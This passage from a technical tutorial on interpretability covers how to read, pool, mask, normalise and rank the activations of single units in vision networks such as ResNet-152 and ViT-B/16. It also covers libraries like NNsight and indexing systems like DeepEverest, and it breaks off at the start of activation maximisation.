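    before = wrapped.layer4.output[:, 122].clone().save()
    wrapped.layer4.output[:, 122] = 0
    scores = wrapped.fc.output.save()
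```

This code reads unit 122, switches it off and saves the resulting class scores. With hooks, the same experiment needs separate functions, a dictionary and code to remove the hooks afterwards. The project page, *NNsight and NDIF*, shows one experiment written with hooks and with NNsight, and the NNsight version is shorter.

PyPI's *nnsight* describes the block's code as running interleaved with the real forward pass. Code that reads layer 4's output waits until the model has computed it. Layers must therefore be read in the order the model runs them, and reading layer 1 after layer 4 is too late. `save()` keeps a value after the block ends but doesn't copy it, so without `clone()` in the example, the next line would set the saved map to zero.

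NNsight's `source` feature can also read some intermediate values inside a module's `forward` method, but this depends on how the developers wrote that method. For models too large for the user's computer, NNsight can send the experiment to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that keeps large models loaded on its machines. Most vision networks are small enough not to need this.

### Wrapping or reimplementing

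In *nnterp*, Dumas (2025) describes the trade-off between the two designs for language models. TransformerLens reimplements each model, which makes the names consistent and the hooks reliable. But someone has to write an adaptation for every new architecture, and the copy may differ numerically from the original and can't use architecture-specific optimisations. NNsight avoids these problems by running the original code, but the user has to handle that code's own names and output formats.

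Those formats can change without warning. In version 4.54 of Hugging Face's transformers library, the layers of Llama and Qwen language models began to return a tensor instead of a tuple containing one. Dumas reports that this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. A script that used `output[0]` to take the tensor out of the tuple would still run, but would select the first item in the batch instead.

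Dumas's library, nnterp, is a small wrapper around NNsight that tries to combine the advantages of both designs. It keeps the original model and uses a dictionary to give its modules standard names, so GPT-2's `transformer.h` and Llama's `model.layers` both become `layers`. Its standard functions for reading a layer's output return a tensor even when the layer itself returns a tuple.

Each time nnterp loads a model, it tests whether outputs have the expected shapes and whether edits change the result. If attention readings are enabled, it also checks that attention weights sum to 1. These tests caught the change in version 4.54 on the day it came out. Dumas says they are sanity checks and that subtle bugs can get past them.

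Vision researchers can't simply switch to nnterp. Dumas tested it only on language models and models built around one, and support for non-causal models, which include ordinary vision transformers, is still future work. Researchers can easily adapt its approach, though, because NNsight's `rename` option accepts any dictionary of names, and a few lines of code can check shapes and edits whenever a script loads a model.

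Wrapping is generally safer for querying units because the values come from the target network itself. Reimplementing makes more sense for studying many transformers, provided the researcher compares each copy with its original.

### Choosing a library

| Library | Models | Can it change activations? | Values outside module outputs | Memory | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TorchLens | Most uncompiled PyTorch models | Yes, since version 2.0 | Yes | Very high if it saves everything | Function names have changed since the 2023 preprint |
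| THINGSvision | Its own collection | Not designed for it | No | One layer's output for the whole dataset | Models outside torchvision need new support |
| Prisma | Over 75 vision and video transformers | Yes | Yes, at its hook points | Depends on how much the cache holds | Each new architecture needs a converter |
| NNsight | PyTorch models in general | Yes | Some, through `source` | Only what the user saves | Scripts can break when the model's code changes |

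A plain hook is still the simplest choice for unit 122 in ResNet-152. For an unfamiliar network, a good approach is to run TorchLens on one image, find the right operation in its log, and then use a hook or extractor for the full dataset. NNsight is more convenient for experiments with many edits.

Users should record the exact version of whichever library they choose. The function named `get_model_activations` in the TorchLens preprint is now `log_forward_pass`, so code copied from the preprint may need changes. TorchLens 3.0.0 was an accidental release, and PyPI directs users to 2.16.0 or 2.17.x instead. NNsight had reached version 0.8.4 by June 2026, and a version number below 1.0 usually means the interface may still change.

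## Reducing a layer's output to one unit's response

To compare how strongly unit 122 in layer 4 responds to two photos, a user needs a single number for each. That number depends on where in the network the user reads the unit and how they combine the values in its activation map. Either choice can change which photo gets the higher number.

### Reading points in a convolutional network

In the last block of layer 4, a user can read channel 122 after `bn3`, after the addition of the block's input or after the final ReLU. These invented values are for one position in two photos:

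| Reading point | Photo A | Photo B |
|---|---|---|
| Output of `bn3` | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Block's input | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Sum, before the ReLU | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| After the ReLU | 1.7 | 2.5 |

Photo A has the higher activation at `bn3`, but photo B has the higher one after the addition, because earlier blocks produced a strong response to photo B and the last block reduced it only slightly. Reading `bn3` makes sense for studying what the last block contributes. For most other questions, the value after the addition is better because it is what the layer passes on.

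Applying the ReLU before taking the mean can change how photos rank when a map has both positive and negative values. Suppose photo C gives 5 at one position and −0.5 at the other 48, while photo D gives 0 everywhere. Before the ReLU, C has a mean of −0.39 and ranks below D. After it, C's mean is 0.10 and it ranks above D. Most queries use the values after the ReLU because the next layer receives them. The values before the ReLU can show whether a zero replaced a slightly or strongly negative value.

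Even moving from a convolution to the batch normalisation right after it can matter. In evaluation mode, batch normalisation turns each value $x$ into

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta,$$

where all the constants are fixed for the channel. If $\gamma$ is positive, photos keep their order. If it is negative, the order reverses, and the photos with the highest activations at `conv3` have the lowest at `bn3`.

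Zimmermann and colleagues found that units in linear layers were the most interpretable on average, followed by convolutional units, which scored slightly higher than batch normalisation units. Layer normalisation units scored lower still. These averages cover different kinds of layers in hundreds of models, so they don't mean that reading a particular unit's activation one step earlier or later makes the unit more interpretable.

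### Reading points in a transformer

ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, represents each token with 768 numbers. Inside each block, the MLP expands these to 3,072, applies GELU to each one, reduces the result to 768 and adds it to the token's running total. "Unit 122 of block 10" could therefore mean one of the 3,072 hidden values or one of the 768 values in the block's output, and sharing an index doesn't connect the two. In torchvision, which numbers blocks from 0, the hidden values are the output of `encoder.layers.encoder_layer_9.mlp.1`, and the block's output is the output of `encoder.layers.encoder_layer_9`.

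The hidden layer is usually a better place to look for interpretable units than the block output. Unlike block outputs, hidden values each pass through GELU separately, which somewhat favors using individual values for individual patterns. GELU also never returns less than about −0.17, so a hidden value near zero means the unit is inactive, whereas block outputs have no such lower bound.

Published studies of "neurons" in vision transformers read activations at different points. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022), which uses CLIP to label units, reads ViT-B/16 after its `encoder` module. That module ends with a layer normalisation, which rescales each token using all 768 of its values, so photos may rank differently there than at the last block. Zimmermann and colleagues read only the linear layers in the attention heads.

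The user also has to choose a token. ViT-B/16 puts its summary token, known as the class token, before the 196 patch tokens. If `hidden` holds a layer's output, these are the main options:

```python
class_token = hidden[0, 0, 122]
one_patch   = hidden[0, 1 + 14 * row + col, 122]
average     = hidden[0, 1:, 122].mean()
```

The class token is the natural choice at the end of the network because torchvision's classifier uses only that token. *Source code for src.model.explained_model*, a module for querying neurons with hooks, takes the first token from any transformer layer the user selects. Using the class token is riskier in earlier layers, where a small object may activate the unit on two patches but barely affect the class token. *DISCOVER* (2023) notes that the MLP blocks in its transformers hold patch-specific information, which a summary function could reduce to one number.

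Some newer models, such as DINOv3, have "register" tokens between the class token and the patch tokens, so averaging over `1:` would include the registers. The class token has no position in the image, so highlighting where a unit responded requires the patch tokens.

### Mean or maximum

Two invented maps for unit 122 show how much pooling matters. The first has one strong peak:

$$\begin{pmatrix}
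0&0&0&0&0&0&0\\
0&0&0&0&0&0&0\\
0&0&0&0.2&0&0&0\\
0&0&0.2&9&0.2&0&0\\
0&0&0&0.2&0&0&0\\
0&0&0&0&0&0&0\\
0&0&0&0&0&0&0
\end{pmatrix}$$

The second has 0.5 at all 49 positions. *Activation Maps*, a tutorial on reading ResNet-50, suggests the mean, the median or a count of the values above a threshold as ways to summarise a map. With the maximum added, the two maps compare like this:

| Pooling | Peaked map | Flat map | Higher |
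|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.2 | 0.5 | Flat |
| Maximum | 9.0 | 0.5 | Peaked |
| Median | 0 | 0.5 | Flat |
| Positions above 0.3 | 1 | 49 | Flat |
| Positions above 1 | 1 | 0 | Peaked |

The peak would have to exceed 23.7 for the first map to have the higher mean. In layer 1, where each map has 3,136 positions, a single peak of 9 adds less than 0.003 to the mean. Mean pooling therefore gives higher values to images in which the pattern is large or repeated, especially in early layers. Maximum pooling gives the same value to a small wheel in the corner and a wheel that fills the picture if their peaks are equal.

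The maximum is more sensitive to noise than the mean. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) proves that adding zero-mean random noise to a map can't lower its expected maximum. The noisy maximum is at least as large as the noisy value at the original peak, which on average equals the original peak. The effect is largest for flat maps, where any position can become the new maximum. If every value in the flat map above gets independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the maximum rises from 0.5 to about 0.72 on average, while the expected mean stays at 0.5. The bias is probably smaller in real maps, where nearby positions tend to have related errors.

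Most published methods use the mean for convolutional layers, including those of Zimmermann and colleagues, Oikarinen and Weng, and *DISCOVER*. Oikarinen and Weng allow any function that returns a single number, and they switched to the maximum for one comparison with human descriptions from MILAN's dataset to make the results comparable. Two descriptions of a unit may disagree simply because they come from images chosen with different pooling.

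*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) tested how much the choice between mean and maximum matters for automatic labels. SemanticLens and CLIP-Dissect each labelled 200 units in the final feature layer of five ImageNet classifiers. The researchers then generated images of each label and measured how strongly they activated the unit, on a scale from 0 to 1. With its best settings, SemanticLens scored 0.542 with the mean and 0.537 with the maximum. CLIP-Dissect scored 0.586 and 0.588. The differences between mean and maximum are much smaller than the standard errors of about 0.03.

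The paper calls SemanticLens's improvement with mean pooling "slight but consistent", but maximum pooling did slightly better with OpenAI's CLIP. The difference was clearer on VGG, an older family of classifiers, where SemanticLens's labels got worse with maximum pooling as the number of exemplars grew. Mean pooling kept the scores fairly stable with two of the three CLIP models used.

Similar averages don't mean that individual units kept the same labels, and the results cover only final layers. For layer 4 of ResNet-152, the mean is a sensible default because the network averages those maps before computing class scores. That reason doesn't apply to earlier layers, where it is worth checking whether using the maximum instead changes the top images.

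### Making a mask

A pooled activation does not show where in the image the unit responded. To show that, researchers usually darken everything except the most active regions. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, gave a widely used recipe:

1. Collect the unit's activations at every position in every image of the probing dataset.
2. Set a threshold $T$ that only 0.5% of these values exceed.
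3. Enlarge the map to the size of the image with bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between values smoothly.
4. Keep the pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold.

For unit 122 and ImageNet's validation set, the first step gives 2.45 million values, of which 12,250 exceed the threshold. This code makes the mask for one image and darkens the rest, assuming `all_maps` holds the unit's maps for the whole dataset:

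```python
import torch.nn.functional as F

prep = weights.transforms()
mean = torch.tensor(prep.mean).view(3, 1, 1)
std = torch.tensor(prep.std).view(3, 1, 1)
picture = (batch[0] * std + mean).clamp(0, 1)

threshold = torch.quantile(all_maps.flatten(), 0.995)
big = F.interpolate(unit_map[None, None], size=(193, 193),
                    mode="bilinear", align_corners=True)
big = F.pad(big, (0, 31, 0, 31), mode="replicate")[0, 0]
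mask = big > threshold
shown = picture * (0.25 + 0.75 * mask)
```

Bau and colleagues place each value at the centre of the unit's receptive field, the area of the image that can affect the value. In torchvision's ResNet, these centres are at pixels 0, 32, 64 and so on up to 192, so enlarging the map to 193 pixels puts each value in the right place. Enlarging it straight to 224 pixels with PyTorch's default settings moves the highlighted region about 16 pixels down and to the right.

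With one threshold for the whole dataset, an image the unit doesn't respond to gets an empty mask. If the user instead keeps the top few percent of each image's map, every image gets a highlighted region, even if the activations are tiny. If a unit responds so rarely that it is zero at more than 99.5% of positions, the dataset threshold is also zero, and a rule that keeps values "at or above" it selects the whole image. The strict `>` in the code avoids this but still keeps every pixel with any activation.

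### What the highlighted region means

The highlighted region is only a rough guide to which part of the image caused the response, partly because the receptive field is much larger. Each convolution or pooling step with a window $k$ pixels wide increases the width of the receptive field by

$$(k-1)\times j,$$

where $j$ is the distance in image pixels between neighbouring positions in the step's input. For ResNet-152, the receptive field is 35 pixels wide at the end of layer 1 and 155 at the end of layer 2. It reaches 1,291 pixels after layer 3 and 1,451 after layer 4. Every value in layer 4, even at a corner of the map, can therefore depend on the whole 224-pixel image. Pixels near the centre of the receptive field usually have the most influence, but a unit that highlights a dog's head may also depend on the grass around it.

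Interpolation also determines the region's size and shape. Suppose one position has a high value and all its neighbours are zero. The mask covers about 630 pixels if the peak is twice the threshold, and about 2,740 if the peak is ten times the threshold. Both regions come from a single nonzero value, so the user can't infer an object's outline from them.

Some labelling methods crop images to the active region before describing them, but it is unclear whether this helps. The SemanticLens researchers suggest that cropping helped their method with small object parts such as mug handles. On a dataset of such parts, their method scored higher than CLIP-Dissect for four of five networks. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) attributes another method's poor results to cropping and questions whether cropping is useful at all. The methods in both comparisons also differ in other ways,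 so neither comparison isolates the effect of cropping.

### Comparing units

An activation of 3 may be ordinary for one unit and extreme for another, because training doesn't require units to share a scale. Multiplying unit 122's output by 10 and dividing the weights applied to it by 10 would leave the class scores unchanged.

A simple solution is to divide each activation by a high percentile of that unit's own activations:

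$$\tilde a_u = \frac{a_u}{P_{99.5}(a_u)}.$$

Suppose unit 122 has an activation of 3.0 and a 99.5th percentile of 4.0, while unit 700 has an activation of 0.9 and a 99.5th percentile of 0.3. Their normalised activations are 0.75 and 3, so unit 700's response is much more unusual. The percentile must be computed from the same kind of value as the activation. Dividing an image's mean activation by a percentile computed from single positions would make most responses look weak.

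Units that never respond have a percentile of zero and need to be left out. Zimmermann and colleagues exclude all units with constant activations, since they have no behaviour to explain.

Normalising is harder when activations can be negative, as in transformer block outputs. After a ReLU, zero means no response, so it makes sense to say that one activation is twice another. In a block output, zero may have no special meaning. Suppose a unit has a median of −2.0 and a 99.5th percentile of −0.1. Dividing by that percentile turns an unusually high activation of −0.05 into 0.5 and a typical activation of −2.0 into 20, which reverses their order.

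Subtracting a typical value first fixes this:

$$\tilde a_u = \frac{a_u - \operatorname{median}(a_u)}{P_{99.5}(a_u)-\operatorname{median}(a_u)}.$$

The two activations are now about 1.03 and 0. Another common option is to subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. Zaigrajew and colleagues describe a score of this kind, which subtracts a unit's mean activation on control images from its mean activation on images of a concept, then divides by the standard deviation on the control images. Neither method determines whether a strongly negative value counts as a response. Later layers can use negative values as easily as positive ones, so the user should look at both ends of the range.

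Normalisation can also make weak responses look important. SemanticLens scaled each unit's responses so that the label with the lowest response scored 0 and the one with the highest scored 1. Random labels from a broad set of objects, colours and textures averaged 0.09 in the last stage of ResNet-50, but about 0.5 in the first two stages. SemanticLens suggests that these labels may not have suited the early units, so every label produced a similar response and the scaling exaggerated the small differences. Reporting the raw range alongside the normalised score makes this problem visible.

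### Checking the setup

Many mistakes in a query produce plausible numbers. These are some of the most common:

| Check | What the output looks like if it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Evaluation mode | An image's activation changes with the other images in the batch |
| Pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1 before normalisation | Activations are far too large |
| The model's own normalisation | Class scores are usually less confident, but exemplars may still look reasonable |
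| Red, green and blue in the right order | Red and blue are swapped in the displayed picture |
| The model's own resizing and cropping | Objects look stretched, or parts of them are missing |
| Exact weights version | Class scores are good, but the unit's exemplars show something unexpected |
| Weights actually loaded | Class predictions are no better than chance |
| Channel index | Exemplars look coherent but don't match someone else's for the same unit |

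Forgetting to set evaluation mode can affect results even after the user corrects the mistake. In PyTorch's training mode, each forward pass updates the averages that batch normalisation later uses in evaluation mode, even inside `torch.no_grad()`. This changes the network's outputs without changing its weights. Calling `eval()` doesn't restore the old averages, so the user has to reload the model. The user can detect the original mistake by checking whether an image gives the same result alone as in a batch with others. Repeating the same call won't reveal it in ResNet, because the same batch gives the same result.

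Missing normalisation is harder to notice. ImageNet models typically subtract 0.485 from each red value and divide by 0.229, with similar numbers for green and blue. Without this step, the network receives the equivalent of a washed-out image whose red values all lie between 0.485 and 0.714, though it may still recognise the main object. *Activation Maps* recommends reversing the normalisation and looking at the images the network receives. The tutorial's code resizes every photo to 224 by 224, which squashes photos that aren't square. The newer ResNet-152 weights come with preprocessing that instead resizes the shorter side to 232 pixels and crops the central 224 by 224.

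Naming the weights in full, as in `IMAGENET1K_V2`, is safer than using `DEFAULT`, which can point to different weights in a later version of torchvision. Weights from outside torchvision may have parameter names that don't match the network's. For example, *Source code for src.model.explained_model* downloads a Places365 file whose parameter names start with `module.`, and removes this prefix before loading the weights. If the prefix is left in place and the file is loaded with `strict=False`, PyTorch skips every parameter and the network keeps its random weights. The exemplars may still look meaningful. Zimmermann and colleagues found that units in an untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance for interpretability, apparently because they responded to colour.

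An index can be off by one if the unit number comes from software that counts from one. It can also select the wrong dimension. In a transformer, `hidden[0, 122]` gives all the values for token 122, and `hidden[0, :, 122]` gives the value of unit 122 for every token. For a block output of ViT-B/16, the first has 768 values and the second has 197.

A fixed test image can catch most of these mistakes. The user picks an image that activates the unit strongly, because many errors produce a zero and would go unnoticed if the correct value were also zero. They save the image file, the preprocessed tensor, and the unit's pooled activation. At the start of each session, they query the unit with both the file and the tensor and compare the results with the saved activation. Differences in the last few digits are normal when the hardware or batch size changes. If the tensor reproduces the saved activation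 but the file doesn't, the problem is in the preprocessing. If neither does, the likely causes are the weights, the mode, the reading point or the index.

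## Finding the images that activate a unit most

Once every image has a single number for unit 122, we can find the images that activate it most by sorting on that number. Database researchers call this a top-k query, where *k* is the number of images to keep. Sorting takes almost no time compared with running the network and storing its outputs.

### One pass over the dataset

A single run over the dataset can find the exemplars of all 2,048 units in layer 4. After each batch of images, the code below adds the new activations to a running list for each unit and keeps the 15 highest. It uses `model` and `weights` from the earlier examples.

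```python
from torch.utils.data import DataLoader
from torchvision.datasets import ImageFolder

data = ImageFolder("imagenet/val", transform=weights.transforms())
loader = DataLoader(data, batch_size=64, shuffle=False)

k, units = 15, 2048
top_values = torch.full((k, units), -float("inf"))
top_ids = torch.full((k, units), -1)
pooled, stored, seen = [], {}, 0

def save_mean(module, args, output):
    stored["mean"] = output.mean(dim=(2, 3)).cpu()

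handle = model.layer4.register_forward_hook(save_mean)
with torch.no_grad():
    for images, _ in loader:
        model(images)
        new = stored["mean"]                       # batch by 2,048
        ids = torch.arange(seen, seen + len(new))
        seen += len(new)
        pooled.append(new)
        values = torch.cat([top_values, new])
        candidates = torch.cat([top_ids, ids[:, None].expand(-1, units)])
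        top_values, order = values.topk(k, dim=0)
        top_ids = candidates.gather(0, order)
handle.remove()
pooled = torch.cat(pooled)                         # 50,000 by 2,048
```

Afterwards, `top_ids[:, 122]` holds the positions of unit 122's exemplars in the dataset, and `data.samples` gives their file names. `ImageFolder` expects one subfolder per class. The loader must not shuffle, because the code identifies images by their position in the loading order. The hook doesn't need `clone()`, since taking the mean already creates a new tensor.

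Few queries need the full 20 GB of maps for the 50,000 images:

| What the user keeps | Size | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Full maps | 20 GB | Any later question about layer 4 |
| Pooled values | 0.41 GB | Rankings and percentiles of the pooled activation |
| One random position per map | 0.41 GB | Approximate thresholds for masks |
| Each exemplar's map for its own unit | 6 MB | Masks for the exemplars |
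| The running lists | 0.37 MB | The exemplars themselves |

Pooled values are usually worth keeping because they let a user retrieve the top 100 images instead of the top 15, or compute `torch.quantile(pooled[:, 122], 0.995)`, without running the network again.

Masks need a percentile of the values at single positions, which the pooled values can't provide. Keeping one randomly chosen position from each map gives a good estimate. Inside the hook, this takes three lines:

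```python
maps = output.flatten(2)                           # batch by 2,048 by 49
n = len(maps)
stored["spot"] = maps[torch.arange(n), :, torch.randint(49, (n,))].cpu()
```

The loop then collects `stored["spot"]` in the same way as the means. This gives 50,000 values per unit, about 250 of them above the 99.5th percentile. The standard error of that share is about 0.03 percentage points, so a threshold set for the top 0.5% will normally select between 0.44% and 0.56% of values.

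Random sampling works much less well for finding the exemplars themselves. A random tenth of the images contains, on average, only 1.5 of the true top 15. *Sampling for Deep Learning Model Diagnosis* (2020) explains that the top k of a sample is a biased answer, and that correcting the bias requires computing activations for the whole dataset, which sampling is meant to avoid.

### Queries about groups of units

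A running list can't be used to answer questions that come up after the run. For example, someone who has seen the exemplars of units 122 and 700 may want the images that strongly activate both. Layer 4 has about 1.4 billion possible groups of three units, so nobody can prepare a list for each in advance.

*DeepEverest* (2021) presents a database system for these questions. Dong He, Maureen Daum, Walter Cai and Magdalena Balazinska developed it, and the University of Washington project page links to the code. The user chooses a group of units in one layer and can make two queries:

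- **Highest activations.** The system combines the group's activations into one number, such as their sum, and returns the k images with the highest result.
- **Most similar images.** The user also chooses an image, and the system returns the k images whose activations in the group are closest to that image's. This is useful for investigating an error. If a classifier mistakes a husky for a wolf, the user can pick the units that responded most strongly and see which other images produce a similar response.

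One obvious way to answer such queries is to compute and store every activation in advance. For ResNet-50 and 10,000 images, this takes 1.35 TB, or 135 MB per image. At 32-bit precision, that is about 34 million numbers per image, far more than ResNet-50 has channels, so the total must count every position in every map. The other obvious way is to store nothing and run all the images again for each query. In *DeepEverest*'s measurements, this took 121.6 seconds, 121.4 of them for forward passes, so any large improvement has to come from running fewer images.

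### How DeepEverest avoids running most images

For each unit, DeepEverest sorts the images by activation and divides them into partitions. Its index stores each image's partition number and the lowest and highest activation in each partition, but not the individual activations. With 50,000 images and 64 partitions, a partition number takes 6 bits, compared with 32 bits for a full activation. Including the partition boundaries, the index takes about 19% of the space needed to store every activation. Building it still requires running every image through the network once.

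To find the 15 images that activate a unit most, the system runs the network only on the images in that unit's top partition. This partition holds about 780 images and must contain all 15, so the system can skip the other 49,000.

For several units, DeepEverest uses a threshold algorithm, which keeps track of how good an image it hasn't run yet could possibly be. These invented activations show how it works for a similarity query on two units, A and B. The chosen image has activations of 2.0 and 1.0, and the distance is the sum of the two differences:

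| Image | Unit A | Unit B | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| q | 1.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| r | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| s | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| t | 4.0 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| u | 3.6 | 0.2 | 2.4 |

Each unit has three partitions of two images. For unit A, they are t and u, then p and q, then r and s. For unit B, they are q and t, then p and r, then u and s. The system stores these partitions and their boundaries, but must run an image through the network to compute its exact activations. Suppose the user wants the three most similar images.

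1. The system runs the images in the partition closest to the target for each unit. These are p and q for unit A, and p and r for unit B. Their distances are 0.3, 2.2 and 1.3.
2. It works out the smallest distance that any other image could have. For unit A, the nearest boundary of an unread partition is 0.9, which is 1.1 away from the target. For unit B, it is 0.2, which is 0.8 away. No remaining image can have a distance below 1.1 + 0.8 = 1.9. This is the threshold.
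3. The third-best distance so far is 2.2. Since that is above 1.9, a remaining image might still be closer, and the search continues.
4. The next partitions add s and u, with distances of 2.7 and 2.4. Neither changes the top three.
5. The nearest unread boundaries are now 3.6 for unit A and 2.8 for unit B, so the threshold rises to 1.6 + 1.8 = 3.4. The third-best distance, 2.2, is below this, so the search stops without running t.

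The sum in the second step is valid because the system has run every image in each partition it has read, so any remaining image must lie in an unread partition for both units. *DeepEverest* gives a small example that follows the same pattern, a search for images similar to one called x5. The threshold starts at 0.2 and later rises to 1.7, where the search ends without running the image x0.

To find the highest activations, the system starts with the top partitions. The threshold is the highest score that a remaining image could reach.

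### What the speed-up and the guarantee cover

*DeepEverest* used less than 20% of the storage needed to save every activation, and answered individual queries up to 63.5 times faster than running all the images again. The gains were smaller for groups of ten units. With 64 partitions, reading one partition for one unit requires running 1.6% of the images, compared with about 15% when reading one partition for each of ten unrelated units. An image close to the target on one unit is also unlikely to be close on all ten, so the search tends to need more rounds before it can stop.

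The system returns the same top k images as a search through every activation, although an approximate variant gives up this guarantee to stop sooner. The paper also proves that the algorithm is instance optimal, a term from database theory meaning that for any dataset and query, the work it does is within a constant factor of the least that any correct algorithm of the same kind could do. A particular query may still be slow. The results are also exact only for the images in the dataset, which may not be good evidence of what the unit detects.

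An index like DeepEverest's is unnecessary for unit 122. The pooled values for all of layer 4 fit in memory, so a user can sum three columns and sort the result in well under a second. The pooled outputs of all 50 blocks in ResNet-152 take only 9.6 GB. DeepEverest makes more sense for querying single positions across many layers, although an index 20% the size of the full 1.35 TB of activations would still take 270 GB.

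Two earlier systems deal with related problems. Vartak, da Trindade and colleagues (2018), in *MISTIQUE*, estimate for each query whether it is faster to read stored activations or run the model again. They decide what to store by calculating the time saved per gigabyte:

$$\gamma = \frac{(t_{\text{rerun}} - t_{\text{read}})\times n_{\text{queries}}}{\text{storage}}.$$

Suppose a rerun takes ten minutes, reading stored values takes almost no time, and the user expects to make ten queries. Storing the pooled values for layer 4 then saves about 14,600 seconds per gigabyte, while storing the full maps saves 300. A user who wants to save at least 1,000 seconds for each gigabyte stored would keep only the pooled values.

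MISTIQUE can also replace each activation with one of 256 levels, each covering an equal share of the values. This takes a quarter of the storage of 32-bit values and works for questions about percentiles, but it is too coarse for finding the images that activate a unit most. If the levels are set separately for each unit, the top level covers about 195 of 50,000 images, and the stored data can't be used to identify the highest 15. For deep networks, Vartak and colleagues report up to 6 times less storage and queries up to 210 times faster.

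*DeepBase* (Sellam, Lin and colleagues, 2018) starts from a concept instead of a unit. The user writes a function that marks where the concept occurs in the data, and DeepBase scores how closely each unit's activations follow it. It processes the data in a stream and can stop once the scores settle. These and other optimisations made it up to 72 times faster than a standard Python version. Stopping early works because a correlation changes little once there is enough data, whereas a top-15 list can change with the last image. Most of the DeepBase experiments use recurrent networks, which process sequences such as text.

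### Visual browsers

A list of exemplars answers a question about one unit. Several interactive tools help with questions about whole groups of images or units.

ActiVis lets a user compare how units respond to chosen images or groups of images, such as those a model classified correctly and those it got wrong. It displays a table with a column for each unit and a row for each image or group, and darker cells show stronger activations. Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (*ACTIVIS*, 2017) developed it with more than 15 engineers and researchers at Facebook. It ran on the company's internal machine learning platform, so it was mainly for Facebook's staff.

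*SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) counts how often each channel is among the most active for the images in a class, then draws a graph of the important channels and how they influence each other. Hohman, Park and colleagues found that InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) recognises a fish called a tench partly through a feature for hands holding fish. They published the code and data along with a web demo, so users don't have to rely on the demo staying online.

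An activation atlas gives an overview of what a whole layer represents. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) ran a million ImageNet images through InceptionV1 and recorded the activations of all the channels at one random position in each image. The UMAP algorithm then arranged these lists of activations on a flat map, with similar ones close together. The researchers divided the map into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell and generated a picture to represent each average. In a middle layer, one area shows animal heads and another shows people. The article and its interactive atlases are still online, with notebooks for making new ones. An atlas is a poor way to study unit 122 alone, because each picture reflects a combination of many units.

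### What exemplars hide

#### The middle of the range

Fifteen exemplar images are 0.03% of the dataset. Suppose unit 122 has an average activation of 6 on its exemplars and 0.3 on the whole dataset. The exemplars then account for 0.6% of its total activation, and a description based on them may not fit the images that produce the other 99.4%.

The remedy is to sample images from the whole range. This code picks eight at random from each of five bands:

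```python
values = pooled[:, 122]
order = values.argsort(descending=True)
edges = [0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05, 0.25, 1]
for start, end in zip(edges[:-1], edges[1:]):
    band = order[int(start * len(order)):int(end * len(order))]
    picks = band[torch.randperm(len(band))[:8]]
    print(start, end, picks.tolist(), values[picks].tolist())
```

If the top band contains dogs, the next other furry animals and the third carpets, "dog" is probably too narrow a label and the unit may respond to fur. Activations often fall quickly after the first few hundred images, so bands based on rank can skip from very strong responses to weak ones. In that case, it helps to sample by activation value as well, for example by taking images at about three quarters, half and a quarter of the maximum.

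#### Concepts missing from the dataset

If a dataset has no satellite photos, adding more images from the same source probably won't reveal that a unit responds to satellite photos. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* acknowledges that even its million images reveal only the activations that occur in that sample.

A better check is to run a second dataset from a different source through the network, with the same preprocessing and pooling, and compare the highest activations. If satellite photos activate the unit twice as strongly as anything in ImageNet, the original exemplars were misleading. If the second dataset produces only weaker activations, this mildly supports the original exemplars, though both datasets may lack the same concept.

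Images can also contain a concept that is missing from the class names. According to the atlas article, ImageNet has very few classes for people, although many of its photos contain them. Someone who only counts the class names of a unit's exemplars could label the unit "tench" when it responds to hands. Looking at the images, preferably with masks, makes this mistake less likely.

#### Near-duplicates

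Photo collections often contain copies, different crops of the same picture and several shots of one scene. These tend to produce similar activations, so they rank next to each other. The top fifteen images may come from only five scenes, and a feature those scenes share by coincidence can then look like a pattern.

The user can start from a longer list and skip any image that is too similar to one already chosen. The pooled values of the whole layer provide a simple measure of similarity:

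```python
kept = []
for i in order[:500].tolist():
    if all(torch.cosine_similarity(pooled[i], pooled[j], dim=0) < 0.95
           for j in kept):
        kept.append(i)
    if len(kept) == 15:
        break
```

The limit of 0.95 is a starting point, and the user should look at some of the rejected images to adjust it. If the limit is too low, the code throws out different photos of the same kind of object. A unit that responds almost only to beagles may then appear to respond to dogs in general. When exemplars are image regions, keeping only one region from each photo also makes sense.

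#### A second concept

If a unit responds equally to two concepts, its top exemplars can still show only one of them. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photos for each class, so its 118 dog breeds have 5,900 photos in total, while violins have 50. If a unit's activations for dogs and violins have the same distribution, and nothing else activates it, the chance that at least one violin appears in the top 15 is about 12%.

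A longer list helps, especially if the user divides it into groups. Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, cluster images using both high and low activations from all the units in a layer. They first divide each unit's activations by their largest absolute value, so units with a wide range don't dominate. They aim to find concepts that a layer represents through several units together, but a user can cluster one unit's top 500 images the same way and look at a few from each cluster.

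In the dog and violin example, the top 500 would contain about four violins, which a clustering algorithm might discard as noise. If the dataset has class labels, a simple alternative is to compute the unit's average activation for each class. The violin class would score about as high as the dog breeds, even if it has few photos. Neither method shows whether the unit responds to dogs and violins separately or to something they share, such as a particular shade of brown.

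## Testing a unit with generated and edited images

If unit 122's exemplars are all brown dogs and brown violins, querying the unit with a blue violin would help show whether the colour matters. Few photo collections contain a blue violin, so the researcher has to make a picture of one by optimising pixels, generating an image from text, or editing an existing image.

### Optimised images

Activation maximisation is the usual name for the optimisation method mentioned at the start. Each step changes the pixels as follows:

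$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x a_u(x),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the gradient $\nabla_x a_u(x)$ gives the effect of a small change in each pixel. This code does it for unit 122, using `mean` and `std` from the masking example and an optimiser that adapts the step size:

```python
model.requires_grad_(False)
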